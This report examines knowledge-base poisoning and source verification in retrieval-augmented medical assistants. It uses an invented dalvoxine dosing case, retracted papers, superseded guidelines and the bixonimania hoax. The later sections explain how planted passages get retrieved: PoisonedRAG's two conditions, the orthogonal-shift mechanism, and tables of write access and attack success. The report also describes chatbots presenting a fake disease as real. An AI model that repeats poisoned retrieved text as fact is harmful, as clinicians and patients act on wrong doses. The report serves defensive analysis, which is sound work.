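# Source verification and knowledge-base poisoning in retrieval-augmented medical assistants

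## How a retrieval-augmented medical assistant works and what it takes on trust

A retrieval-augmented medical assistant answers health questions by searching a collection of documents and having a large language model write an answer from the results. Researchers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The collection, called the knowledge base, may hold journal abstracts, clinical guidelines, web pages or a hospital's own records. Developers turned to RAG in medicine because a model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training and can state without retrieval) stops at the date of its training data, while guidelines and drug labels keep changing. They also wanted to give clinicians sources they can open, which a model can't reliably supply from memory.

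The assistant's answer depends on the documents it retrieves. If one of them is false or out of date, the assistant can repeat the error with a reference attached. The error may also be deliberate. Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or altering material in a knowledge base to make the assistant give wrong or harmful answers. Source verification means checking that a source exists, is authentic and current, supports the claim, and is good enough evidence for how it is used.

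Doctors already use such tools daily. More than 950,000 US clinicians asked one assistant, OpenEvidence, 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to a JAMA study summarised in *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the medical site iamedicale. A third of the questions were about treatment and 14% were about diagnosis. The study measured use and did not test whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for the company.

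### From document to answer

This report uses one invented case throughout. The current guideline limits a drug named dalvoxine to 40 mg a day. The previous edition allowed 80 mg, but the guideline committee halved the limit after reports of harm. A doctor asks the assistant for the maximum daily dose. In one version of the case, the knowledge base still contains a copy of the old edition. In the other, an attacker has planted a page that looks like guideline text and gives the limit as 80 mg.

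The first step is collecting documents. Developers mostly choose whole collections, since nobody can read 24 million abstracts before loading them. They assume that each item in a reputable collection is reliable, and that an item that was right when it was added is still right. *Contradictions in Context* (2025), a study of outdated and conflicting documents in medical RAG, notes that there is little systematic research on handling them and no established guidelines. Security researchers have also done little work on protecting the knowledge base. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135 works by the stage of the pipeline they address, and found 42 mainly about attacks on the knowledge base before retrieval but only four mainly about defending its integrity.

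Software then splits each document into passages, which the assistant stores and retrieves separately. The biomedical benchmark *MRAG* (2026) cuts textbooks into passages of at most 1,000 characters, about one long paragraph. This method relies on each passage keeping its meaning outside its document. The first page of the old dalvoxine guideline may carry a notice that a new edition has replaced it, but the paragraph with the dose does not. Unless the developers store the guideline's date and status with each passage, the dose is stored with no sign that the guideline has been replaced.

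Next, a second and smaller neural network turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. When a question arrives, the same kind of network embeds the question too. The retriever, the component that ranks passages, commonly scores each one by the inner product of the two lists, as Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*:

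s(q, p) = f(q) · f(p) = f₁(q)f₁(p) + f₂(q)f₂(p) + … + f_d(q)f_d(p)

Here q is the question, p is the passage, f is the embedding network and d is the length of the lists. A higher score means a closer match. Older retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question instead of using embeddings.

Neither kind of score contains a term for truth, date or publisher. Two dalvoxine passages that differ only in the figure 40 or 80 are about the same subject in nearly the same words, so they will score nearly the same against the doctor's question. Which of them comes first may hang on a detail of phrasing. This is the central assumption of the whole design: that a relevant passage is a true one. On an honest and current collection it mostly does no harm. (An attacker can do better than a tie, by writing the passage to fit the expected question.)

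The assistant then passes the top-k, the k highest-ranked passages, to the language model. In the toolkit that Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) built for *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, k is 32 by default, and the software places the passages before the question. The model receives a WHO guideline and an encyclopedia paragraph as the same sort of text. It can use the contradiction between the two dalvoxine passages only if both are in the top-k, which won't happen if several copies of the old edition fill all the places.

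Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. Readers tend to assume that the model used each cited passage and that the passage supports the sentence before the citation. The basic design enforces neither. More elaborate systems let the model decide whether to search, or search several times, but the model still writes its answer from the top-ranked passages.

### Collections and assistants in use

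Many research systems use the same few collections. The sizes below come from the toolkit of Xiong and colleagues, except for the guidelines. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) added those to the toolkit for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*.

| Collection | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Abstracts of biomedical papers | 23.9 million abstracts |
| StatPearls | Reference articles for clinicians | 9,300 articles, 301,200 passages |
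| Textbooks | Works that US medical students use | 18 books, 125,800 passages |
| Wikipedia | General encyclopedia | 6.5 million articles, 29.9 million passages |
| Clinical guidelines | Texts from nine bodies, including NICE, the WHO and WikiDoc | 723,000 passages |

Hospitals add their own protocols and patient records to an assistant's sources, and some assistants also search the open web when a user asks a question. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system built on about 300 guidelines from NICE, England's clinical guidance body, and notes that a hospital could replace them with its local protocols without changing the rest of the system. The people who maintain those protocols would then, in effect, decide what the assistant answers.

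Commercial assistants differ mainly in the range of sources they use. UpToDate Expert AI has the narrowest range. Its maker, Wolters Kluwer (2025), states that the answers draw solely on the company's own expert-written and peer-reviewed reference work, whose editors continuously review journals, trial data and drug labelling.

OpenEvidence searches more widely. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, describes it as RAG on curated sources with explicit citations. The company has content agreements with JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine. It uses labels to tell users why it cited a source, and defines them in *Why Was This Source Cited?* "Highly Relevant" means that the company's retrieval algorithm rates the evidence as directly usable for the question, "Top Journal" means that a highly regarded journal published it, and "New Research" means that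 it appeared within the past year. These labels are useful hints, but a two-year-old paper without one may be current or long refuted. In July 2026 the company added a feature that rates the quality of the literature by GRADE, an established framework for judging how much confidence medical evidence deserves (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). In December it opened an enterprise version, compatible with any electronic health record, to every US health system (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Outsiders have trouble examining any of this. The librarian Michelle Kraft, quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, could not assess the sources or the precision of the search because access requires a US clinician's identification number.

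OpenAI has a free product for clinicians and another for institutions. *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the help page for the free version, lists peer-reviewed studies, public health guidance and clinical guidelines as sources, and explains that ChatGPT chooses among them automatically. It leaves the checking to clinicians, who "should independently verify information as appropriate". For the institutional version, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link to patient records in Epic, a widely used hospital record system, and direct connections to nine official datasets, including PubMed and the drug-label database DailyMed. Physicians gave 4,363 ratings to answers that used connected records, and 99.1% of the ratings were "safe". The announcement mentions no test in which the records themselves were wrong.

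All three makers describe who publishes their material. This protects against a random web page about dalvoxine, but much less against the superseded edition, which came from the right publisher.

### What retrieval buys

The best-known figure in favour of medical RAG is a gain of "up to 18%", from a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, which tested six models on 7,663 multiple-choice questions with and without retrieval. The 18% is the relative gain for one model, GPT-3.5, whose average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, or 11 percentage points. Most of that gain came from two sets of research questions whose answers could be found in PubMed abstracts. GPT-3.5 rose from 36.0% to 67.4% on one of these sets, but gained less than three points on each of the three sets of medical examination questions. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did slightly worse with retrieval on all three examination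 sets.

Accuracy depended heavily on which collection the model searched. On the second set of research questions, BioASQ, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 74.3% without retrieval to 60.4% when it could search only StatPearls with BM25. Passages that don't contain the answer can therefore lower accuracy even when nobody has tampered with them.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't show where such losses arise. Kim and colleagues therefore had medical experts follow the evidence through each stage. The team took 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. The team also drew 1,924 "must-have" statements from expert-written answers, each a single fact that an adequate answer needs. Nine medical students compared each of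 the top 16 retrieved passages with these facts and traced which passages the models had cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the answers were correct and complete, without knowing which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. In all, they made 80,482 annotations.

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any of the needed facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages did. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, a difference of twelve answers in 200. Llama's share fell by one point, but the share of needed facts it included also fell, by 5.3 points. Omissions were worst when retrieval had failed to find the evidence, which suggests that the models left out facts they would have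 included without retrieval.

GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study. The study had used that dose to measure how the body handles the drug, but it did not address safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

The raters agreed only moderately on what was factual (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), so differences of a point or two in these results mean little. Both models were also old by 2026. In a later revision, the team tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5.4, on separate examination questions and published clinical cases. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score on the clinical cases by five points. An improved pipeline, which rewrote the search query using the model's initial reasoning and filtered out irrelevant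 passages, recovered most of that loss. Seven of the nine models did better with this pipeline than without retrieval, but the two strongest did not. Kim and colleagues did not test OpenEvidence or any other proprietary clinical system.

Retrieval seems to add little where a strong model already has the knowledge, and published tests seem to cover mostly that kind of knowledge. They rarely include last month's guideline, a local protocol or a patient's own record, where the authors expect retrieval to matter most. For example, a model trained before the committee halved the limit for dalvoxine will give 80 mg from memory, and can only get to 40 mg through retrieval. That dependence also makes a bad passage dangerous, and nobody had planted anything in the collection that the experts examined.

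### Poisoning and other sources of a wrong dose

If the assistant wrongly answers "80 mg", the error may have come from the knowledge base or the model's training, or it may have no identifiable source. People often confuse these cases, which need different remedies.

Training-data poisoning puts false text into the material a model learns from. Alber and colleagues tried this attack on medical language models. A false dose, for example, then becomes part of the model's parametric knowledge, so it can appear even with retrieval switched off, and there is no passage to delete. Makers' statements can leave the distinction between training and retrieval unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described models trained on leading PubMed journals "as well as constrained web search" of bodies such as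 the Food and Drug Administration. A reader can't tell from this which documents the assistant looks up and which it only learned from.

Xu and colleagues stress that an attacker can poison a knowledge base by changing only the external material, without touching the model or anything the user types. The false dose stays in the collection and can reach every later user whose question retrieves it. But maintainers can search for the planted passage, and deleting it and all its copies removes the source of the error. The same is true of the superseded edition, which no attacker planted.

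A model can also invent the dose, a failure known as hallucination. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the company's view that closing UpToDate Expert AI off from the wider web eliminates this risk. The expert evaluation gives reason to doubt that supplying passages is enough. When Llama-3.1-8B was given 16 passages, a third of the references it produced came from outside them. In the subset that Kim and colleagues checked by hand, they could not confirm the existence of 77% of these outside references. For GPT-4o, the figure was 13% of a much smaller number of references.

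*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) separates invented claims that a program can check against the collection from those that need wider evidence or an expert. If the only dalvoxine passage gives 40 mg and the answer gives 80 mg, comparing the two exposes the mistake. But if the 80 mg comes from a planted passage, the comparison misses the mistake because the answer matches its source.

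## How false material enters a medical knowledge base

The outdated dalvoxine guideline is still in the knowledge base only because nobody rechecked the copy. A medical knowledge base can pick up a lot of false material this way, through normal publishing and poor maintenance. Some also comes from companies promoting their products, from hoaxers, and potentially from people who want an assistant to give a harmful answer.

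### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its support for the findings, but the paper stays in circulation. The journal publishes a notice, usually as a separate document, and marks the copy on its own site. Copies that people downloaded earlier don't change.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a large public collection of research papers, for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. Gracia estimated that the collection held about 12,229 of them, or one in three. In health and biology, the share was close to half (about 8,831 of 18,553). For 115 of 145 papers checked more closely (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

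Developers use peS2o to train models, so this count shows what comes in when people copy the literature in bulk, not how many retracted papers are in any assistant's knowledge base. Many developers also fill knowledge bases by bulk copying. Not every retracted paper is false. Duplicate publication was a reason given in about a tenth of the notices and plagiarism in another tenth, and neither makes a result wrong. Errors or unreliable results were a reason in 27%, and manipulated peer review or paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) in 22%. A single AI model did the readings behind these estimates, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

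A developer could catch most of these papers by looking them up in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers Gracia checked there. PubMed also labels retracted papers, but it does so in a separate field, so a developer who keeps only titles and abstracts loses the label. Human authors also overlook retractions. Later works cited 212 of those 397 papers a year or more after journals had retracted them.

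A language model may not recognise a retracted paper when a passage from it is retrieved. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles from all fields and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access, so they had to rely on parametric knowledge. To make the test as easy as possible, Thelwall chose articles that had drawn heavy attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B still answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%. All three were wrong about the same 125 articles. They often explained that the text showed no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they had only scanned the title and abstract for one.

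The models did much better when the text was marked as retracted. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified the retraction in eight of nine answers. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the models' explanations for their mistakes. The models also can't make up for a missing mark by judging the science. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors of method in published articles, they reported some in most of the articles from every journal, and one model reported them in nearly all.

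### Superseded guidelines

An outdated guideline is harder to catch than a retracted paper because it was good advice when it was published and nobody has declared it wrong. A public database lists retractions, but there seems to be no equivalent list of replaced guidelines, and no published count of how many are in medical knowledge bases.

The nearest measurement comes from law, in another part of Gracia's study. The European Union corrects mistakes in its legislation by publishing a separate document, a corrigendum, and leaves the original text unchanged. In a public dataset of EU acts, 1,989 of the 2,082 mistakes that Gracia could test were still uncorrected. Many were trivial. In a random sample of 100, Gracia classified 46 as serious, or 20 without the most debatable category. One French text requires records to be kept for "at least one year", and the correct period, two years, is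 in a separate document, as is the correct number for dalvoxine.

Copies also spread to sites the publisher doesn't control. Gracia found at least 124 of the corrected mistakes on ordinary web pages, 113 of them on sites outside the EU's control. Even if the dalvoxine committee took its old edition offline, an assistant that searches the web could still find the 80 mg limit on a university's teaching page.

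Gracia tested whether models can tell which version of a text applies by showing five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. Adding the name of the act made no difference. When Gracia labelled each version with its date and identified the correction as a corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65%.

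This was an easy test because the label made the answer almost obvious, but it suggests that a capable model would use a date and status stored with each dalvoxine passage.

### Weak and promotional web pages

An assistant that searches the open web also picks up pages that no medical editor chose. A clinic that advertises an unproven treatment writes for patients, in the words they use, so a retriever may well rank its page highly even though the clinic isn't trying to attack any assistant.

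Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary search results, rely on web pages in this way and reach far more people than any clinical assistant. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examines which pages the overviews cite on health. In mid-September 2026, the researchers submitted to Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers then compared the cited pages with the first five ordinary results for the same question.

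The overviews cited only 44.4% of those ordinary results. They drew more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The pages they cited scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria.

Those criteria mostly concern whether a page discloses its author, date, references and conflicts of interest. A page can meet all of them and still be wrong. The planted dalvoxine page, for example, could easily have a named author and a recent date. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the overviews. Those with citations listed 8.5 pages on average, against at most five ordinary results, and pages further down a list of search results tend to be weaker. The shift towards commercial publishers is real, but the longer lists may explain some of the gap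 in scores.

The overviews were often poor. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Graded by GPT-4.1 against the physicians' criteria, the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. About 18% of the overviews on high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6% of those on low-risk questions.

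The team found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Some overviews may faithfully repeat bad pages while others make correct statements that their sources don't contain, but the study did not test that explanation. A reader therefore can't assume that a well-supported answer is correct when the assistant chose its sources from the open web.

### Bixonimania

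The best-documented case of an invented disease in AI answers is bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up with her team to show students how text on the web ends up in the output of language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they spread it in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review.

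The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It put the condition's prevalence at 1 in 90,000 and reported software that could detect it with 92% accuracy. According to its entry on the server, the preprint was received on 15 April 2024, approved on 25 April and posted on 26 April. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a randomised trial and went through the same process in only two days, from 4 to 6 May.

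Both preprints were full of signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the listed university doesn't exist. They list funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The acknowledgements in the first preprint include a professor at the Starfleet Academy, for the use of her laboratory on board the USS Enterprise, and its results section contains the statement "this entire paper is made up". The second preprint describes a trial of "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

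Any attentive reader would have noticed. But none of the jokes is in the first preprint's abstract, which is short enough to be stored as a single passage. On its own, that passage describes a rare disorder with a prevalence and a promising diagnostic tool. (It does give the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.)

Chatbots started to repeat the claim almost at once. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's summary of reporting in Nature. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that the AI search engine Perplexity repeated the claim too.

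Some of the questions named bixonimania, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that when she described only symptoms, the first answers suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned hours in front of a screen.

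In November 2024 the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports that, among 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India, those with more severe darkening spent more time at screens. Its discussion section presents bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

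Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after Nature had asked the journal about the citation. The retraction notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*) refers to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" and records that the authors disagree with the decision. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second preprint (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024, *Bixonimania*), with a notice citing "fabricated and non-authentic content", and it took down the first as well. By then, a paper whose own text stated that it was made up had been online for almost two years. Tangermann reports that ChatGPT still gave inconsistent answers, first telling Nature that the condition was probably made up and then, a few days later, describing it as real.

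Copies remained available after the originals were removed. Late in 2026, at least one search index still held the full text of *Bixonimania*, with the line "You are already at the latest version" and no mention of the withdrawal. The Cureus retraction is a separate record with its own identifier, and a stored copy of the article's text does not show it. To learn of the retraction, a hospital that loaded the article in 2025 would have to look for the notice or wait for someone to complain.

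#### Training or retrieval?

The experiment can't show how the claim got into each answer. Osmanovic Thunström mostly attributes it to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But she also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the false answers a direct consequence of training data. It offers no evidence for this, and its text is labelled as AI-generated.

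The first blog post went up in mid-March 2024, so the word was at most six weeks old when the chatbots first used it in April. Developers normally need months to turn newly collected text into a released model. Copilot and Perplexity search the web as they answer, so they more likely found the word through live retrieval than learned it in training. The blog posts may have mattered more than the preprints, since the first preprint was online for only the last five days of April and the second was not online that month.

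A third possibility for some answers is that the model had no information about the disease and treated it as real because the question named it. Copilot could have produced "intriguing and relatively rare condition" this way, since the phrase includes no details that would require a source. Gemini's explanation is more specific, which suggests that it drew on the hoax material, unless the question had already mentioned blue light. By 2026 the claim had circulated long enough to reach a model through either training or retrieval.

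Settling the matter would require a log of the pages each chatbot fetched, or answers to the same questions with web search switched off. The accounts in Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American include neither, nor do they give the number of times each chatbot was asked and the number of times it repeated the false claim. The experiment is good evidence that a few obviously fake pages can be enough to make a chatbot repeat a false claim, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely its own assistant is to do so.

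### Who can write to what

Osmanovic Thunström wanted people to discover the hoax. An attacker with the same idea would leave out the jokes and could put the false text in any of several places.

| Place | Who can add or change material | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public web page | Anyone | The assistant has to search the web and rank the page highly |
| Preprint server | Anyone with a manuscript | Screening by the server, without peer review |
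| Journal database | Authors, by way of editors and publishers | Peer review, delay and the risk of retraction |
| Hospital upload queue | Staff, contractors and connected software | A login and, in some hospitals, a reviewer |
| Vendor feed | The vendor's editors and engineers | The vendor's own controls |
| Vector store (the database of passages and embeddings) | Administrators and software with write access | Access controls |

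Publishing a web page costs almost nothing, but the page competes with every other page on the subject, and an assistant that searches only a closed collection can't find it. Pages about bixonimania had no competition because no one else had ever used the word. A page with a false dose for a common drug would compete with thousands of accurate ones.

A preprint looks more scholarly, but the server's screening did not stop a paper that listed a cartoon villain as a funder. Peer review is a higher barrier, though not a reliable one. *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, in The Scientist, describes a case report about a healthy man with his heart in his abdomen, which was plagiarised from a 2015 April Fools' joke. The journal Medicine published the report, then retracted it in August 2025. Wolters Kluwer owns both Medicine and UpToDate. Nothing suggests that the report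 got into UpToDate, but a collection that admitted everything from a well-known medical publisher would have included it.

Inside a hospital, fewer people can add to the knowledge base, and each has more influence over it. A local protocol may be the only document on its subject, so if it is wrong, little else in the knowledge base will contradict it. An attacker with a stolen password could upload a false protocol, or a tired pharmacist could upload last year's version by mistake. If the assistant also retrieves from patient records, everyone who writes a note adds to the knowledge base. Some systems also accept updates from outside the hospital, and the attack simulation MedThreatRAG assumes a semi-open system of this kind.

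A vendor feed delivers guidelines, drug labels or journal articles straight into the assistant. Few people can change a feed, but a single change reaches every customer, and customers have usually paid so that they don't have to check the content. Someone with write access to the vector store, the last stage before retrieval, can bypass editors and reviewers, and could even alter a passage's embedding without changing its text. Anyone with that access can probably do other damage too, so a hospital would want to protect the store even if poisoning were not a concern.

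#### Is PubMed open to injection?

Anyone can search PubMed and download its records, but readers can't add to it or edit it. New records come mainly from publishers, for journals that the US National Library of Medicine has accepted, and from articles in PubMed Central, the library's archive of full texts. Xian and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that an attacker could inject text into PubMed because it is publicly accessible.

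To get the 80 mg dose of dalvoxine into PubMed, an attacker would therefore have to get a paper accepted by one of these journals, with the dose in its abstract, and wait for publication. Paper mills have placed large numbers of fabricated papers in journals, so someone with money and patience could do it. But the attacker would have to satisfy an editor while also wording the abstract so that a retriever would select it, and could not quietly revise it if the assistant failed to retrieve it. Researchers avoid these difficulties when they start a laboratory attack with the planted text already in the collection.

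Bixonimania reached PubMed Central about seven months after the first preprint, in one sentence in the discussion section of an article by Banchhor and colleagues on another subject. The article's abstract doesn't mention it. A knowledge base built from full texts would therefore have included the disease, but one built from PubMed abstracts, like the one in Xiong and colleagues' toolkit, would not.

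The developer's own copy of PubMed is more vulnerable than PubMed itself. Many teams download PubMed once, or take a ready-made version shared by another team, and search that. Anyone who can change the copy can add an abstract that no journal ever published, and it will look like all the others. Xian and colleagues may therefore be right that an assistant built on PubMed is exposed, but the reason has little to do with PubMed being public.

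### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately poisoning the knowledge base of a clinical assistant in use. The closest case is Bixonimania, an experiment that affected general public chatbots rather than a hospital's system. The researchers consulted physicians and patients to keep it harmless.

A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison a medical knowledge base. A clinician who spots a wrong answer will probably blame the model or the cited source. Outsiders can't inspect the commercial collections, and a hospital that discovered a planted protocol would have little reason to announce it. But the motive is less obvious than in most computer crime. A thief who breaks into a hospital's computers can sell the records or demand a ransom, whereas planting a false dose earns nothing. A company that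 wants assistants to recommend its product does have a financial motive, but it can act on it legally by publishing flattering web pages.

For now, then, a maintainer has much more reason to expect a retracted trial or last year's guideline than an attacker's page.

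## How a planted document gets retrieved

An attacker who has placed a false page in the knowledge base still needs the assistant to retrieve it. The page that gives 80 mg as the limit for dalvoxine may be one of several million passages, and it has no effect unless the retriever ranks it near the top when a doctor asks about the dose. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions for a successful attack. The planted text must be among the top-k passages for the question the attacker has chosen (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

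### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues designed an attack to meet both conditions and tested it on 100 general-knowledge questions from each of three public datasets. The knowledge bases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and planted five short texts that supported it. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the assistant gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. The paper's abstract gives a 90% attack success rate, and most later attacks are compared with it.

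The test favored the attacker. The researchers planted five texts for each question and the retriever passed five texts to the model, so planted texts could take every place, leaving the model with only its parametric knowledge to contradict them. The result also depended on the model. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on one of the datasets with GPT-4o-mini and a different set of 100 questions. The retriever again selected 96% of the planted texts, but the assistant gave the wrong answer to only 62% of the questions, down from 97% in the original test.

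To show that an attack needs both conditions, Zou and colleagues also planted texts that were built to meet only one of them. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google:

| Planted text | Planted texts that reached the top five | Questions with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Strings of characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
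| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and a false statement | 96% | 97% |

The retriever always selected copies of the question, since nothing matches a question better than itself, but the copies contained no answer for the model to repeat. Even without added text to help them rank, about half of the false statements reached the top five, which was enough to produce the wrong answer to 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, another of the datasets, 99% of such statements reached the top five. An ordinary false document is most like these plain statements. The superseded dalvoxine guideline, for example, can meet the retrieval condition because it is about the drug and its dose.

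### Why the added text barely lowers the score

A question with a false statement attached ranks almost as high as the question alone. Xian and colleagues studied this in retrievers that use embeddings and found that the extra text does change the embedding, but mostly in a direction that doesn't affect the score.

Their explanation depends on the angle between embeddings. Two embeddings are orthogonal if they are at right angles, in which case their inner product is zero and the retriever treats the two texts as having nothing in common. Xian and colleagues took a question q, added a text t whose embedding was close to orthogonal to it, and embedded the two together. The result was roughly the question's own embedding plus a sideways shift v:

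f(q + t) ≈ f(q) + v, where f(q) · v ≈ 0

The score of the combined text against the question is therefore

f(q) · f(q + t) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

This is about the score that the question would get against itself.

A toy example with embeddings of only two numbers makes this easier to picture. Let the question be (1, 0), a vector of length 1. The added text shifts it sideways by 0.5, so the planted passage is at (1, 0.5). Many retrievers compare embeddings by their cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the planted passage:

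cosine = 1 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 1 / 1.118 ≈ 0.89

A genuine passage at (0.6, 0.8) would also have length 1, but its cosine with the question would be 0.60, so the planted passage would rank higher. The planted passage would also have the higher inner product with the question, at 1 compared with 0.6. Its cosine would fall to 0.60 only if the added text pushed its embedding sideways by 1.33, which is more than the length of the question vector.

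Measurements on real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers, come close to this picture. In MedCPT, a retriever trained on PubMed searches, the shift was at 96–99° to the question on average, and the inner product with the question changed by less than 2%. In Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the shift was at 93–99° and the inner product changed by less than 5%. Xian and colleagues observed this pattern in the retrievers they tested but did not prove that every retriever must behave this way.

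The attack also works because genuine passages don't score very high. In MedCPT, the five best passages from medical textbooks were at an average angle of 41–53° to the question, depending on the question set, or a cosine of about 0.75 to 0.60. (The toy passage is at the low end of this range.) In Contriever they were at about 70°, a cosine of roughly 0.34. A passage that answers a question is usually worded quite differently from it, which is fine in ordinary use because the retriever only has to rank that passage above the others. But a planted passage can be much closer to the question than the best genuine passage, and so rank above it.

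Two texts can be nearly orthogonal and still be about the same subject. Xian and colleagues found that two random batches of medical examination questions were about 70° apart.

### The test on medical collections

Xian and colleagues then tried the attack on medical material. They used three collections (the textbooks, StatPearls and a random sample of about 2 million PubMed abstracts) and three retrievers (MedCPT, Contriever and SPECTER, which is built for scientific papers). They took three sets of exam questions and two sets of research questions, and attached five kinds of text to them: invented personal details, invented diagnostic information, and false general-knowledge passages from three datasets. This gave 225 combinations. They counted an attempt as successful if the planted document was one of the top two results for its question.

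The planted document ranked in the top two 58% to 100% of the time, and the figures were slightly lower when counting only first place. Results varied widely by question set. On MedQA, whose questions are long patient histories averaging 177 tokens (words or parts of words), the document reached the top two at least 95% of the time in every combination. On BioASQ, whose questions average 17 tokens, Contriever ranked it in the top two only 58–64% of the time, while the other two retrievers did so 80–99% of the time. A doctor's question about the maximum dose of dalvoxine would be about as short as those in BioASQ.

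The researchers suspect that long questions are easier to exploit because the added text changes the overall meaning less. This fits MedQA but not the example they give, PubMedQA, whose questions average only 24 tokens. They also conclude that the choice of collection matters little, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 success rates for StatPearls are identical to those for PubMed to two decimal places. The paper doesn't comment on this, though it is surprising for two collections so different in size and content.

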